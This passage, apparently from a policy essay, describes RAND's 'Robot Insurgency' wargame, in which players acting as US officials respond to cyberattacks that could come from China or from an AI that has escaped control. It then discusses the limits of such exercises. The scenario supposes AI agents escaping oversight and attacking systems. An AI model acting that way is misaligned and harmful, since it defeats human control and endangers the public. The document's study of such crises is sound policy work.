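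RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise used a narrower scenario. Players acted as senior American security officials during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents and had to decide on a response before they knew who or what was behind it. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI that had escaped control. Beijing could be a partner against a runaway AI, but officials who blamed China might retaliate. An incident channel would be useful in this situation, provided the Americans believed the messages sent through it.

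Exercises leave out some of the pressure real officials would face. A player who trusts China and turns out to be wrong doesn't lose an election or a war. Players know the organisers have planned a crisis, so they may look for one sooner than a duty officer would. When Americans play the Chinese side, they can mistake their own idea of Beijing's interests for its actual policy. Mixed teams would help, but a Chinese official in a room with Americans might guard a real threshold for retaliation as carefully as in a negotiation.
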